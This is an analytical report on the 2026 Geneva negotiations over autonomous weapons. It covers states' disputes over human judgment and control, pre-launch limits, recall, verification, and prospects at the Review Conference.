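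This standard suits a minefield that an army has left behind, but it is much less precise for a searching munition. If the munition's purpose is to destroy any enemy radar in a district, a commander could say it still serves that purpose as long as a radar might appear. It is clearer when a fixed deadline has passed, although the deadline itself can be wrong.

China proposed that developers incorporate appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities "as needed". That would move the decision to the development stage, before anyone has planned a mission, and let the developing state decide whether the weapon needs such a mechanism at all.

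Ireland and others worried that a long time could pass between a person's judgement and the weapon's effects. In response, the United States proposed adding a measure to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or otherwise monitor and intervene, to the extent feasible and as the rules require. In doing so, it acknowledged that limits set before launch may not always be enough, although its proposal would have allowed a state to argue that recall was not feasible.

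### A decision before activation, or a continuing duty

The longest argument on 1 September was about whether to write "human judgment and control" or "control and human judgment". Israel preferred the second wording and said the first, which was older, could suggest continuous human control of a weapon in operation. Pakistan replied that placing "human" only before "judgment" could suggest that the machine controls itself. Its delegate said people are the ones "who bound the geographic area, who limit the duration, who set the target profile". This reply is strong because it treats pre-launch limits as a form of human control, which answers much of Israel's concern.

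A related sentence in the chair's draft mattered more in practice. It allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the expected effects that the use would comply with the law. Norway read this as suggesting that a decision before activation is enough. It may often be enough, but the duty of constant care can require a new assessment when circumstances change. Pakistan feared that a state could satisfy the text by making the determination in good faith, regardless of its ability to restrain the weapon afterwards.

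Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore objected that this would contradict the idea of autonomy and would be impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Finland noted that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack, although an autonomous weapon's own software might still be able to. Norway replied that the proposal did not demand constant control, only that someone be able to apply a judgement to the weapon at the moment the law requires one.

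Norway's version would still rule out some weapons that have no receiver. A munition that stays over a district for six hours, when civilians may return, would need to be able to receive a recall order. Singapore's example of an air-defence gun firing at a missile ten seconds away does not show that Norway's version is unworkable, because the relevant judgement comes when the crew switches on automatic fire.

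Sri Lanka took a stricter view than either. It called "indirect" control a legal loophole that would reduce human control to programming before a mission or remote oversight. If its view prevailed, pre-launch limits would not be enough without real-time supervision.

The near-final text kept the order that Israel preferred. Türkiye stated for the record that references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of use. States that want to rely only on limits set before launch can therefore cite the report's history, while other states can still cite the duties in existing law.

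### A minimum or a menu

Delegates also disagreed about whether the listed measures were duties. The ICRC considered each one a minimum that always applies, although the details vary. It noted that the list was already very general and set no maximum area or time. Bangladesh wanted clear obligations and complained that wording such as "can limit" made safeguards optional.

Canada and Australia held that the law requires different measures in different circumstances, so a state need not apply them all. Israel and Finland regarded the listed measures as examples. Norway praised the chair's introductory wording because it described the measures as neither mandatory nor optional. That wording may have helped states reach consensus, but it gives planners little guidance.

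The ICRC's objection is persuasive for limits on time and area. Every munition already has a maximum range and endurance, so requiring someone to choose and record tighter limits would rarely prevent a lawful attack. The flexible view is stronger for recall, because jamming or a lack of time can make recall impossible.

The ICRC's own treaty proposal is much more demanding than anything in the Geneva text. It would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. For the rest, it would combine several restrictions:

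- targets that are military objectives by nature;
- limits on duration, area and scale, including the number of attacks;
- use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects;
- supervision and the ability to intervene, as far as feasible.

This approach excludes the weapons that are hardest to control and restricts the others. The December text contained weaker forms of much of this, but no ban on weapons that target people. The deleted ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit came closest to the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons. On 1 September the ICRC asked the chair to restore a reference to objectives "by nature" from an earlier draft. Even the December text had only "military objects", a wider phrase that could include a van full of soldiers.

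### Verification

The negotiators built almost no verification into the text. The December version relied on each state to review and test its own weapons, train their users, and maintain "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that might violate IHL. The only exchange with others was voluntary, covered review practices rather than results, and could be limited for national security or commercial secrecy.

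The text did not provide for international inspectors, and it did not require states to declare weapon types, deposit mission files or show logs to anyone outside the state. Peru was willing to drop the word "internal", which could have left room for outside investigators. Ukraine argued that the duty to suppress and investigate violations does not fall exclusively within a state's internal jurisdiction. Neither position amounted to a system of inspections.

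The later changes made the text an even weaker basis for checking. They removed traceability, so a state can comply with the report without recording what its weapon sensed or why it attacked. They also removed the clause on modified weapons, so the report no longer says explicitly that an army should review new targeting software, although existing law may still require it.

The Geneva text therefore recommends some pre-launch limits but gives no outsider a way to audit them.

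### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group's report left open whether its elements would become a treaty, a political declaration or something else. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, including 66 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. ThePrint reported in March that Russia and the United States were among the states that opposed new binding rules, arguing that existing law is enough. Türkiye said before the adoption that the group's work should not become a step towards a legally binding instrument.

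The group's mandate to draft elements ended in 2026, and the convention's Review Conference was to decide the next mandate in November. Even Türkiye said that the agreed elements would provide "a solid basis" for further work, according to the United Nations transcript.

Under a new mandate, negotiators could restore the cap on attacks, require human approval for changes to mission parameters, or add a duty to keep logs. They could also set numerical ceilings, which no Geneva draft has contained. But the convention works by consensus, so any of the states that opposed these clauses in September can block them again.
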